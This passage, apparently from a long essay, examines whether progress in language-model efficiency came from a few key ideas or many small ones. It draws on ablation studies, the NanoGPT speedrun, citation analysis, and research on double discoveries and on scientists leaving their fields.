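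A stronger claim is that compute also determines when good ideas appear. Karpathy thinks hardware and software limited deep learning for decades, and innovations whose benefits depend on scale suggest how. A method might do slightly worse than its rival on a small computer but three times better on one a thousand times larger. A researcher who tests it on the small computer will reasonably drop it. Once larger computers are common, several groups may test it and see that it works, and whoever publishes first will seem unusually insightful. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, which fits this pattern.

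Cheap computing power still doesn't remove the need for ideas. Search and learning, the general methods Sutton recommends, are ideas too, and people had to invent versions of them that could use the new machines. There may have been few such ideas, and faster computers would have made each one more valuable. Sutton's lesson is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's guess that AI needed only a handful of insights.

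Someone also has to back a method before computers are powerful enough for it. By 2020 scaling looked like a safe investment, as Sutskever said, but it had not earlier. In 2013 a commenter under the *Lone Genius Bias* post guessed that the easiest path to AGI was to throw "a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem". He did not expect Google's attempt to work, but thought one might with the computers and researchers available 35 years later. He was right about the direction but, like most people who agreed with him then, saw no reason to back it yet.

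## Whether the gains come from a few ideas or many

Yudkowsky guessed in 2011 that AI still needed about ten big insights, while Hanson expects most of the value of innovation to come from small steps. Researchers have since measured how much some advances contributed, and the two most detailed measurements seem to contradict each other. In a reconstruction of language-model research from 2012 to 2023, two ideas account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains. In a public contest that began in 2024, almost the same share of the gains came from changes that an outside classifier rated as shallow or moderate.

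### Replacing one part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which ideas had produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They started with ablation tests, which replace one part of a working system with an older version and measure how much worse the system gets. They used a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. After each replacement, they retuned the size of the training steps and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss.

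No single replacement made a difference as large as a factor of 2. The largest effect, a factor of 1.87, came from whether the network rescales its internal numbers, to keep them in a manageable range, before each layer's calculation, as modern models do, or afterwards, as early Transformers did. Adjusting the parameters with AdamW, the usual modern method, instead of the older SGD saved a factor of 1.67. A newer way of telling the model where each word stands in the text saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, saved a factor of 1.17. The choice of schedule for shrinking the training steps made less than 5 per cent difference.

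Some of these savings overlap. If the separate gains multiplied, four of the changes should together have given a factor of 3.55, but Gundlach and colleagues measured 1.33. For the same reason, going from an LSTM to a modern Transformer gave a factor of 7.9, not the predicted 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation test to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine might run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts weren't designed for it, so the test can exaggerate how much the modern engine contributed. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers will probably overcount small improvements in the same way. It's hard to say by how much, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many training runs, while a comparison of individual runs gives 2.7.

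Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied their 7.9 by published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: better data (about 3), better ways of splitting text into pieces (about 1.6), and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of the model's parameters for each word (about 2). The product is about 76, and 22,000 is about 290 times larger.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues think they missed most of the gain because their test model was so small. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and compresses everything so far into a memory of fixed size. A Transformer can use every earlier word within its reach directly, weighting each by how much it matters for the next one.

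For each design they fitted a curve of the form

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can get below on that text. The exponent α describes how fast extra compute helps. It came out at 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, a difference that looks minor and isn't. Give a Transformer ten times more compute, and its loss above the floor falls by a factor of 10^0.093, or about 1.24. To get the same fall, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067) times more compute, which is about 24 times. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its compute. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77 for the training runs of 2017.

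By contrast, the later refinements save about the same proportion of compute at any size, since a Transformer without four of them has an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern Transformer's.

The other idea whose value grows with scale is a corrected rule for dividing a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times more compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that the two should grow about equally, by roughly a factor of three each for the same increase in compute. Their rule is named after their model, Chinchilla. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small test models, an incomplete count of parameters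 and one badly chosen training setting.

The penalty for following Kaplan's rule grows with the compute budget. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive gives a penalty of about 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24, so nobody training a small model in 2020 would have noticed much wrong.

Gundlach and colleagues got their total by extending both effects to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

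| Source of the gain | Factor | Natural logarithm | Log share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| All the other improvements counted | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

The top two rows together account for the 88 per cent. The total of 3,360 is about 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Even if hundreds of forgotten improvements made up the whole difference, the two big ideas would still account for about 72 per cent of the larger total.

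The few largest ideas account for a much smaller share of the gains for someone with little compute. In tests on a tiny model, switching from LSTM to Transformer gave about a 6-fold gain. On a log scale, that is about 41 per cent of the 76-fold total, which includes published estimates for data and other improvements. Gundlach and colleagues think that at 10^16 operations, about a millionth of the 2023 budget, all the progress since LSTMs may amount to only a 20-fold gain.

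An old idea whose advantage grows with compute can also look like a stream of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the efficiency of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. It rises by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. The series contains no new ideas after the first model, so the apparent progress comes entirely from using more compute. A steady rise in efficiency over a decade therefore doesn't show that researchers were steadily finding improvements.

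### How firm the 88 per cent is

The LSTMs in the experiment used at most about 10^17 operations, so the reconstruction extends the curves to budgets around 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI, writing about an earlier version of the paper, called this "heroically extrapolating". Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the extrapolation matters by making the gap between the two exponents 25 per cent larger or smaller. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two big ideas supplied most of the gain in every version, so the conclusion that a few ideas dominate is much better supported than the figure of 3,360.

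The LSTM's exponent is probably the least reliable number. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers well, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, because people stopped using them. Gundlach and colleagues tuned both designs in the same way and checked that one-layer LSTMs did better than two-layer ones. But they admit that thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTMs' results and shrink the gap. Less of the credit would then go to the Transformer, and more to the many people who did the tuning.

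The 22,000 figure is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that Ho and colleagues' method may overstate progress by about a factor of ten. If he is right, the true total is nearer 2,200 and the reconstruction exceeds it. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months. Two other estimates, six months and seven and a half, are close to this but may not support it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the three numbers describe different things, and that both of the training numbers are misleading.

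The reconstruction also leaves things out. An online reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the ablation tests covered only six changes. It lists methods in the published recipes of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues never tried, such as storing the model's working memory in compressed form and training it to predict several words at once. The objection is fair for today's models, though the study stops at 2023. The missing methods also wouldn't necessarily support the view that progress comes from many small ideas. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that mixture-of-experts designs also get better with scale. It cites one paper that puts their gain at a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations, and another that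 puts it at 20 with only a hundredth of that compute. If the reconstruction used 7 instead of 2 for mixture-of-experts, three ideas would account for about 97 per cent of a larger total.

Data is a more serious omission, because many people contributed to better text. Some collected more of the web, others improved the extraction of clean text from web pages, and others trained filters to predict which pages would make a model better. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports gains of a factor of 12.0 from newer text and 3.7 from newer recipes, which would multiply to 44. But when Patel and Han directly compared the 2019 recipe and text with those of 2025, the gain was only a factor of about 1.57 a year, or roughly 15 over the six years, so these gains seem to overlap too. Their period begins after the Transformer, and no single idea dominates it the way the Transformer dominates the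 longer history.

The Transformer's 72 per cent also depends on counting it as one idea. The 2017 design combined a particular form of attention, run in several parallel copies, with a way of marking word order and other parts, some of which were already familiar. Gundlach and colleagues compared whole designs, so their experiment can't show how much each part contributed to the factor of 352. Someone who thinks progress comes from many contributions could say the Transformer was a package of them. I find this only half convincing as an account of the numbers, since piecemeal refinement of LSTMs had not produced the same effect, but it does mean that "two ideas" is a minimum.

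### A contest with every step on record

In May 2024 Karpathy published a program that trained a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, in 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher, turned beating that time into a contest that became known as the NanoGPT speedrun. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) fix the chips, the text and the target loss of 3.28. Entrants can change almost anything else, but must run their program enough times to show that its average loss meets the target. Every record comes with its code.

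The NanoGPT speedrun record fell to about 3 minutes by January 2025. It stayed there until July and then dropped to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025). By March 2026 it was 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), 31 times faster than at the start. The latest reported record is 77.34 seconds, which Wang (2026) attributes to a project that uses AI to improve AI.

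METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified the 77 records up to March 2026 with help from the AI coding tool Claude Code. The records came from 36 contributors. METR rated a record as shallow if the contributor had adopted a software library or tuned a setting, and as moderate if adapting a known method took real expertise. It rated a record as deep if it contained a novel idea or one borrowed from another area in a way that wasn't obvious, and as a breakthrough if it was new research that others widely adopted.

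Shallow and moderate records together gave a factor of about 21 out of a total of 31, or about 89 per cent of the gain on a log scale. Deeper records gave the remaining factor of about 1.5. METR also sorted the records by where the idea came from. Ideas that contributors imported more or less unchanged gave a factor of 6.7 (about 55 per cent of the gain on a log scale), ideas they adapted gave 3.0 (about 32 per cent), and ideas they invented for the contest gave 1.6 (about 14 per cent).

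One of the largest imports was FlexAttention, a newly released tool for programming attention efficiently. Switching to it cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03, about a tenth of the total gain on a log scale. METR calls the library sophisticated but says the contribution was essentially to switch to it, so "shallow" describes what the contestant did. The engineers who wrote the library may have needed a good deal of insight, but the count doesn't include their work.

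The individual steps were uneven, though much less so than in Gundlach and colleagues' history. Twenty records improved on Karpathy's time up to January 2025. The four largest improvements made up half of the log gain over that period, and the largest alone made up 14 per cent. Several of those four combined multiple changes. On average, each of the first 20 records made training about 15 per cent faster, and each of the next 56 made it about 1.3 per cent faster.

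### The contest's one breakthrough

The best-known idea from the speedrun is Muon, an optimizer, which is the procedure that uses a model's errors to adjust its parameters. For each layer, training produces a matrix, or table of numbers, that gives the direction in which to adjust the layer's parameters. A few patterns of change usually dominate this matrix, so the model learns mostly along those. Muon evens out their strengths. Any matrix G can be written as U × S × Vᵀ, where S holds the strength of each pattern, and Muon keeps U × Vᵀ and drops S. Calculating this exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

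Jordan reports that a model trained with Muon learned about 1.5 times as much from the same amount of text as one trained with the standard optimizer, and that Muon added less than 2 per cent to the running time. Its introduction cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, which is 7 per cent of the contest's total speedup, measured on a log scale. Including two later records that refined Muon raises its share to about 14 per cent.

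Muon was a new combination of older parts. Its method of repeated multiplication goes back to a 1933 paper by Günther Schulz. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested using that method to speed up an earlier optimizer called Shampoo, and Bernstein sent Jordan the draft. Jordan's group found the best settings by trial and error, many of them in an earlier contest on small photographs. It is hard to say whether Muon came from one person's insight. Somebody had to see that the parts would work together, but the idea also depended on a theorist who shared a draft and an experimenter who could test it cheaply.

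Muon's share of the contest's gains, measured in logs, almost certainly understates its importance. Neal notes that the developers of the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it for large-scale training, whereas a setting that suits a three-minute run may be useless outside the contest.

### Who set the records

Jordan's name is on nine of the 20 records that improved on Karpathy's time up to January 2025. Those nine cut the time from 45 minutes to 7.8, which is 64 per cent of the log gain over that period. He shared five of them, and if the people named on each record split the credit equally, his share of the gain is 44 per cent, even though ten people had their names on records in that period.

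That looks like a heavy tail, but Jordan had started the contest, and he made the easy gains before many others were trying. He set his last record of that period on 8 November 2024, and over the next eleven weeks seven other people cut the time from 7.8 minutes to 2.9.

The list of records also leaves out failed attempts. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students took the record from 81.8 seconds to 81.2 in May 2026. They tried a couple of dozen changes to the optimizer, the attention, the schedule and the architecture, and about a third failed at the first test. Most of the rest also made the model worse, or slowed the program down by more than they saved. Other people had been tuning the existing version for months, so it was hard to replace any part of it with something better.

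The change that worked was a new addition to attention. In each step of attention, part of the output repeats information about the current word that the model already has. A published method subtracts that part entirely, but when the students tried this, the loss was slightly too high. They then let the model learn how much to subtract in each of 36 places. This took about 15 lines of code and improved the loss just enough for them to shorten the training run from 1,440 steps to 1,410. The 0.7 per cent gain took three people with access to expensive chips weeks of work, so even a small contribution to this contest can be difficult.

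### Why the two results point opposite ways

Most of the disagreement comes from where each history starts. The speedrun began with Karpathy's program of May 2024, which was already a Transformer, and Hoffmann and colleagues had published the Chinchilla rule two years earlier. Those are the two largest steps in Gundlach and colleagues' history, so the speedrun's records could only include later improvements. If someone had started the speedrun in 2012 with an LSTM, the Transformer would have been one of the records, and by far the largest.

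The contest also keeps the task the same size, so a method that is twice as good at 124 million parameters counts as a factor of 2, whether it is a hundred times as good at 100 billion or doesn't work there at all. Jordan concedes that some of the speedrun's tricks probably won't work on larger models. In October 2024 he scaled the then-current version up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 for $233, against $576 for Karpathy's program. That cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, compared with a speedup of about 3.5 times on the small model by then. Most of the gain carried over, though 1.5 billion parameters is still small by the standards of 2026.

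The contest is also weak evidence of how hard it was to come up with the ideas, because entrants could borrow from anywhere. Early entrants were mostly catching up with published research, which METR thinks is why only one of the first 20 records came from a new invention, against a third of the later ones. METR cites analyses by Whitfill and by Hans Gundlach, the lead researcher of the ablation study, which both estimate that the compute efficiency of training has improved about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year since OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 in 2019. The contest's 31-fold gain in 22 months is equivalent to about 6.5 times a year, but the same gain spread over the seven years since GPT-2 is about 1.6 times a year. The contestants therefore seem to have gathered in under two years much of what the whole field had worked out over seven.

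Gundlach and colleagues estimate a faster rate, 2.1-fold a year, for models trained with the typical compute budgets of notable models from 2012 to 2023. The difference is consistent with the biggest ideas helping more at larger scale, but the comparison is rough because the estimates cover different periods.

A commenter on *we run out of data in 2028-2031* points out that the ablation tests on a 3-million-parameter model found about a threefold gain from modern refinements, while the speedrun got about a tenfold gain from what the commenter considers basically the same ones. The refinements weren't quite the same, since the speedrun's first tenfold gain included Muon and FlexAttention. Still, refinements may be worth more than a test on a tiny model suggests, particularly when many people spend months fitting them to one another.

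Together, the two studies describe a field in which a very large step comes every several years and many small ones follow. Between the large steps, progress accumulates through small improvements, as in Hanson's locomotive example. Over a decade, a couple of ideas account for most of the gain, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the gain became that large only because companies spent much more on compute.

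### Counting citations instead

Both studies cover only the training of language models. In 2018 Hanson proposed a test that could cover all of machine learning and compare it with other sciences. Researchers cite important papers more often than minor ones, so if a field advances in unusually large steps, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. He said the test could change his mind about AI.

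Hanson started from a review published that March in the journal *Science*. According to the review, if each paper's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and year, the results for most disciplines fall on the same curve. A paper with ten times the average number of citations is therefore about as rare in one of these disciplines as in another. Hanson took this to mean that most fields are about equally lumpy, and he predicted that recent machine learning would look much like the rest. He thought the data to check this already existed, even though the change in machine learning had begun only five years earlier, but he did not do the check in his post.

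Progress could be uneven even if every field were equally lumpy. Citations in each field follow a roughly lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, so a small share of papers collects a large share of the citations. In *Lumpiness*, Rice asks why ordinary lumpiness wouldn't be enough for one AI project to leap ahead of the others. Rice also describes a case that no measure of individual papers would detect, in which many small insights each have almost no effect until the last one is added and the system suddenly gets much better.

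Hanson later added a caveat that weakens the test further. Researchers might cite papers according to their rank within the field, regardless of how large each advance is. Suppose the best idea of the year saves a factor of 100 in one field and the next best saves a factor of 2, while in another field the best two save factors of 1.2 and 1.1. If researchers in both fields cite the best paper most and the next best somewhat less, the citation curves will be identical. Hanson thought it would be surprising if citations hid such large differences in lumpiness between fields. But the same review reports that a paper's chance of getting a new citation grows with the number it already has. That process can produce similar citation curves in every field, whatever the size of the underlying advances.

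Citations may also miss important work in machine learning. Jordan announced Muon with a write-up on his website and a public code repository. Many of the improvements that cut the speedrun time in 2025 had appeared only in the contest's own code. Jordan has said that he sees no relationship between publishing a good-looking paper about an optimizer and having an optimizer that works, and that he "only trust[s] speedruns". A few days after his original post, Hanson suggested that patent values might be a more direct measure than citations. Patent values would at least measure an advance in money, but they would miss Muon too, since Jordan gave it away.

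## Whether the key ideas would have arrived without their authors

The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the measured gain in language-model efficiency, but we can't infer from the size of that gain how long the field would have waited for them without their inventors. Researchers can look for indirect evidence by counting how often people have had the same idea independently, studying fields that suddenly lost an important scientist, and timing how long rivals take to catch up with a leader.

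### Counting double discoveries

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

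The American sociologist Robert Merton collected about 260 cases of multiple discovery. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which would mean that discoveries with only one author are the ones that need explaining. He still thought genius mattered. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes a genius as someone whose discoveries other people would eventually have made, though it would have taken many of them. Suppose a researcher has five important ideas, and for each one a different rival is two years behind. All five ideas would still arrive without her, but if each builds on the one before, the fifth could arrive up to ten years late.

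Critics said the 1922 list was imprecise about what made two discoveries the same, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*. The definition makes a large difference to the count. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found some kind of parallel effort for 105. Counting only the cases where more than one effort succeeded or came close, the number falls to 72, or 38 per cent of the total. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, two decades before Bell Labs, but he probably never built one because the materials of the time weren't good enough.

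Independence is also hard to establish. Thomas Hancock developed a process for vulcanising rubber, but apparently only after he had studied a sample of Charles Goodyear's. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) identifies possible simultaneous discoveries by looking for papers that later research uses in similar ways. Of 80 papers in its annotated sample, 34 acknowledged an independent counterpart, while in another 30 the same researchers had spread one finding over several papers.

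Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, extend the search to citation records for more than 40 million journal articles. They treat influential papers as versions of the same breakthrough if each displaced the same older paper, and conclude that breakthroughs do come in multiples. Their definition is generous enough to pair James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA with Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's, although Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data. Their statistical result seems more useful. A few discoveries have many near-duplicates, and most have hardly any.

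A list of double discoveries also leaves out the discoveries that nobody duplicated. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, gathers several attempts to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. Assuming they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where teams deposit finished protein structures in a confidential database before publication, more than one team had worked on 2.9 per cent of the proteins.

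Clancy calculates that if an author drops an idea and someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. Important ideas attract more people, and if the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance of a 20-year gap falls to 12 per cent. Clancy takes this as a sign that science has plenty of backup for its most important ideas. But at 10 per cent a year the average wait is still ten years, a long time in a field where the compute needed for a given result has been halving about every eight months.

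He thinks the ideas least certain to have arrived anyway are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Machine learning may have many such ideas. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. Reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with a citation measure of how far each paper redirected later research. The measure misses some influence because it counts only citations between ICLR papers, but the result suggests that experts can't easily see which ideas to pursue. Potter is less worried, because his list includes inventions whose importance people recognised late, such as electrical induction. He calls this weak evidence, though.

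*Position* (2024), an argument for publishing negative results in machine learning, complains that people in crowded subfields keep working on the same problems and inventing similar methods. Many of these near-duplicates are probably never published. Huang notes that ideas in machine learning spread within months because researchers post their papers online before review. A researcher who sees her idea online in March is unlikely to publish it as her own in July. Fast publication can therefore hide rivals who were close to the same idea, so a low count of double discoveries in machine learning wouldn't show that its researchers were hard to replace.

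### Double discoveries in machine learning

Backpropagation had the most discoverers. It uses the chain rule to work backwards from a network's error and find how much each parameter contributed to it. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general calculation in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, as a way to track rounding errors in computer programs. Paul Werbos set out a version in his 1974 Harvard thesis and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a version in 1985, a year before the famous paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, who acknowledged that Parker and LeCun had found variants independently.

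The different versions of backpropagation share the same core calculation, and there is no good evidence that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams learned it from Linnainmaa or Werbos before publishing in 1986. If any one of them had not worked on it, the method would probably have arrived at about the same time. But the versions from the 1970s had little effect on neural network research for a decade. Merton argued that repeated discoveries are useful because scientists often overlook a published finding until someone makes it again. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams also showed that a network's inner layers could learn useful features by themselves, which gave other researchers a reason to care about the method. It is harder to say who would have shown this in their place.

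The variational autoencoder is a cleaner case. It is a network that learns to compress an example, such as a photograph, into a few random numbers and to rebuild the example from them, so that new random numbers produce new examples. Backpropagation can't pass through a random draw, so the designers wrote each random number z as

z = μ + σ × ε

where ε is noise from outside the network, and the network calculates only the average μ and the spread σ. Backpropagation can then adjust the parameters that produce μ and σ.

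Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted "Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes", which introduced the reparameterisation trick, on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind posted a paper with the same trick and a very similar model 27 days later. In a revised version of their paper, Kingma and Welling say that the other group worked independently. Michalis Titsias and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla presented a method based on the same trick in June 2014. Without Kingma and Welling, the trick would have appeared about a month later. The episode shows that the discovery didn't depend on one particular specialist, but all three groups specialised in the same branch of statistics, so it doesn't show that the discovery could have been made without that expertise.

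Residual networks are harder to judge. By 2015 researchers knew that adding layers to an already deep network often made it worse, even on the examples it had trained on. On 3 May 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber posted a paper on highway networks, in which each layer calculates

y = T(x) × H(x) + (1 − T(x)) × x

Here x is the layer's input, H is its ordinary calculation, and T is a learned gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the input passes through unchanged. On 10 December Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft posted a paper on residual networks, which have no gate and calculate y = F(x) + x, where F is the layer's ordinary calculation. If every gate in a highway network is fixed at one half, each layer calculates (H(x) + x)/2, which is the residual formula divided by 2.

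Kaiming He and colleagues cited highway networks as concurrent work in their paper on residual networks, so they knew about them when they wrote it, but that doesn't tell us when they had their own idea. They also noted that highway networks had not become more accurate at extreme depths. Their own networks did, with up to 152 layers, and won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 3.57 per cent. Schmidhuber's view is roughly that the key idea was to let the input through unchanged, which the field already had in May 2015. If the key idea was instead to do this without gates, there was no second discoverer, though it seems unlikely that the field would have taken long to try removing a part from a published design.

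With reasoning models, the later group certainly knew about the earlier one. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. The company showed that the model's results improved with more reinforcement learning, or training by reward, and with more time to think, but it did not publish the method. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with a detailed paper. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, against 79.2 per cent for o1. The two models had similar abilities, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how similar their training was.

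However, DeepSeek was working in this direction before o1. In February 2024 it published an algorithm for training a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, and later used it for R1. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a reasoning model with a broadly similar recipe on the same day as R1. This makes it more likely that somebody would have developed reasoning models without OpenAI, though perhaps not in four months. o1 showed that the approach worked, which made it much less risky for rivals to commit their compute to it.

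### How long a lead lasts

Four months is a fairly ordinary delay. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Most leading Chinese models are open, but the two figures measure somewhat different things, since the first also covers open models from American companies such as Meta.

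The short lag suggests that the leading laboratories don't have a secret method that keeps them ahead for years. But rivals can copy by reading papers, hiring people who know how something works or training on the leader's answers, so independent discovery would probably take longer than three to seven months. A shortage of chips can also lengthen the lag, because a developer may understand a method well before it has enough to train a comparable model. Tuning a model to published tests may make the lag look shorter than it is.

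### The Transformer

No one has identified a second group that independently developed the Transformer. Eight researchers at Google introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need*, posted on 12 June 2017. Many of its parts were already public. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added attention to a translation model in 2014, and the residual connections came from Kaiming He and colleagues.

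Other people were also trying to stop processing text one word at a time, which makes poor use of chips that do many calculations at once. Five weeks before the Google paper, researchers at Facebook posted a translation model that instead used convolutions, a technique best known from image recognition. It also used attention, but only as one component. The Google model relied on attention to relate the words to one another, without word-by-word processing or convolutions. It scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, against 26.4 for a combination of several Facebook models.

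Attention had been public for nearly three years when "Attention Is All You Need" appeared, and no other group had built a translation model on attention alone. If the chance of another group doing so had been 30 per cent a year, a three-year gap would happen about a third of the time, and at 10 per cent a year it would happen nearly three-quarters of the time. The gap therefore favours the lower rate by about two to one, which is weak evidence that the field would have waited long for someone else. The chance was also probably rising, because Facebook had just given up word-by-word processing and many well-funded groups worked on translation.

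On the other hand, the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, and a translation test in 2017 could show only a small part of it. So it is partly one of the ideas Clancy describes, which look important only afterwards. Without the 2017 paper, a delay of one to three years seems a reasonable guess, but the evidence can't rule out a much longer one. If a second group had been six months from the same design, it would have stopped when the paper came out and left no record of its work.

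The field might also have found another design that did nearly as well. Li and colleagues make a similar point about the theory of computation, where Alonzo Church's formulation could have become the standard one instead of Alan Turing's. Even if the Transformer was a singleton, it was the work of several people. "Attention Is All You Need" states that its authors contributed equally and are listed in random order. It credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace word-by-word processing with attention, and Noam Shazeer with much of the form the attention took.

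### When scientists disappear

Deaths and dismissals come closer to an experiment, because they often remove a scientist for reasons unrelated to how well the research was going. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who had died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5 to 8 per cent compared with similar researchers whose eminent co-authors were still alive, and it did not recover. The decline depended more on how similar their research topics were to the dead scientist's than on whether they had worked in the same place.

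Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin then looked at whole areas of research in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died early between 1975 and 2003 and compared the areas those people worked in with similar areas whose leading figure survived. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in the area. Other researchers published about 8 per cent more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive.

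These results suggest that an established field can do without its star. The studies measure the loss of the star's later work and influence. They don't show that someone else would have made the star's famous discoveries, since those were already published when the star died.

In April 1933 the new Nazi government began to remove Jewish and politically unwelcome academics from German universities, including nearly a fifth of the mathematics professors. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Fabian Waldinger compared departments that lost many people with departments that lost few or none. He found no detectable fall in the output of the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained, even when they had lost very eminent colleagues.

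Students and departments did suffer. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger found that doctoral students in mathematics were 10 percentage points less likely to become full professors if the quality of their department's professors was one standard deviation lower, roughly the gap between a typical department and a clearly weak one. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), he found that when a department lost 10 per cent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the loss persisted, partly because stars had attracted other good scientists. When a department lost 10 per cent of its buildings to Allied bombing, its output fell by only 0.05 standard deviations and later recovered.

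The First World War offers a more direct test of whether separated scientists find the same things. Clancy describes a study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Waldinger, in which the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent after the war began. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike every year of the war. This is evidence against the strongest version of Merton's hypothesis, which implies that the two sides should have gone on working on much the same subjects. However, the titles are evidence about ordinary papers, not about the few most important ones.

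Some of this probably applies to machine learning. If a leading researcher left the field, close collaborators would probably lose something, and newcomers would take over some of the work, perhaps with better ideas. A laboratory might also find it harder to recruit, as the German departments did. The comparison with bombed buildings probably doesn't apply, because a laboratory that lost its computers couldn't run its experiments. Even if newcomers fill a gap, they may take several years, which is a long time in a field where only about five years passed between the Transformer paper and ChatGPT.

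Merton also warned that discoveries are inevitable only if enough capable people are working on the problem, and that nobody knows how many are enough. He argued that if funders tried to avoid duplication by supporting a single group, the discovery might not come for some time. The larger of the two models in the Transformer paper trained in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips, so hundreds of groups could have run the same experiment. If the next method of that importance shows its advantage only in training runs that a handful of companies can afford, fewer people will be able to find it independently than could have found the Transformer in 2017, even though far more people now work in the field.

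## How much researchers differ, and what hiring the best ones has achieved

A field can quickly replace a lost researcher if the next person is nearly as good, so how much it relies on a few people depends partly on how much better the best researchers are than the good ones. Scientists' output differs enormously, but many things besides ability can affect it.

### Unequal output

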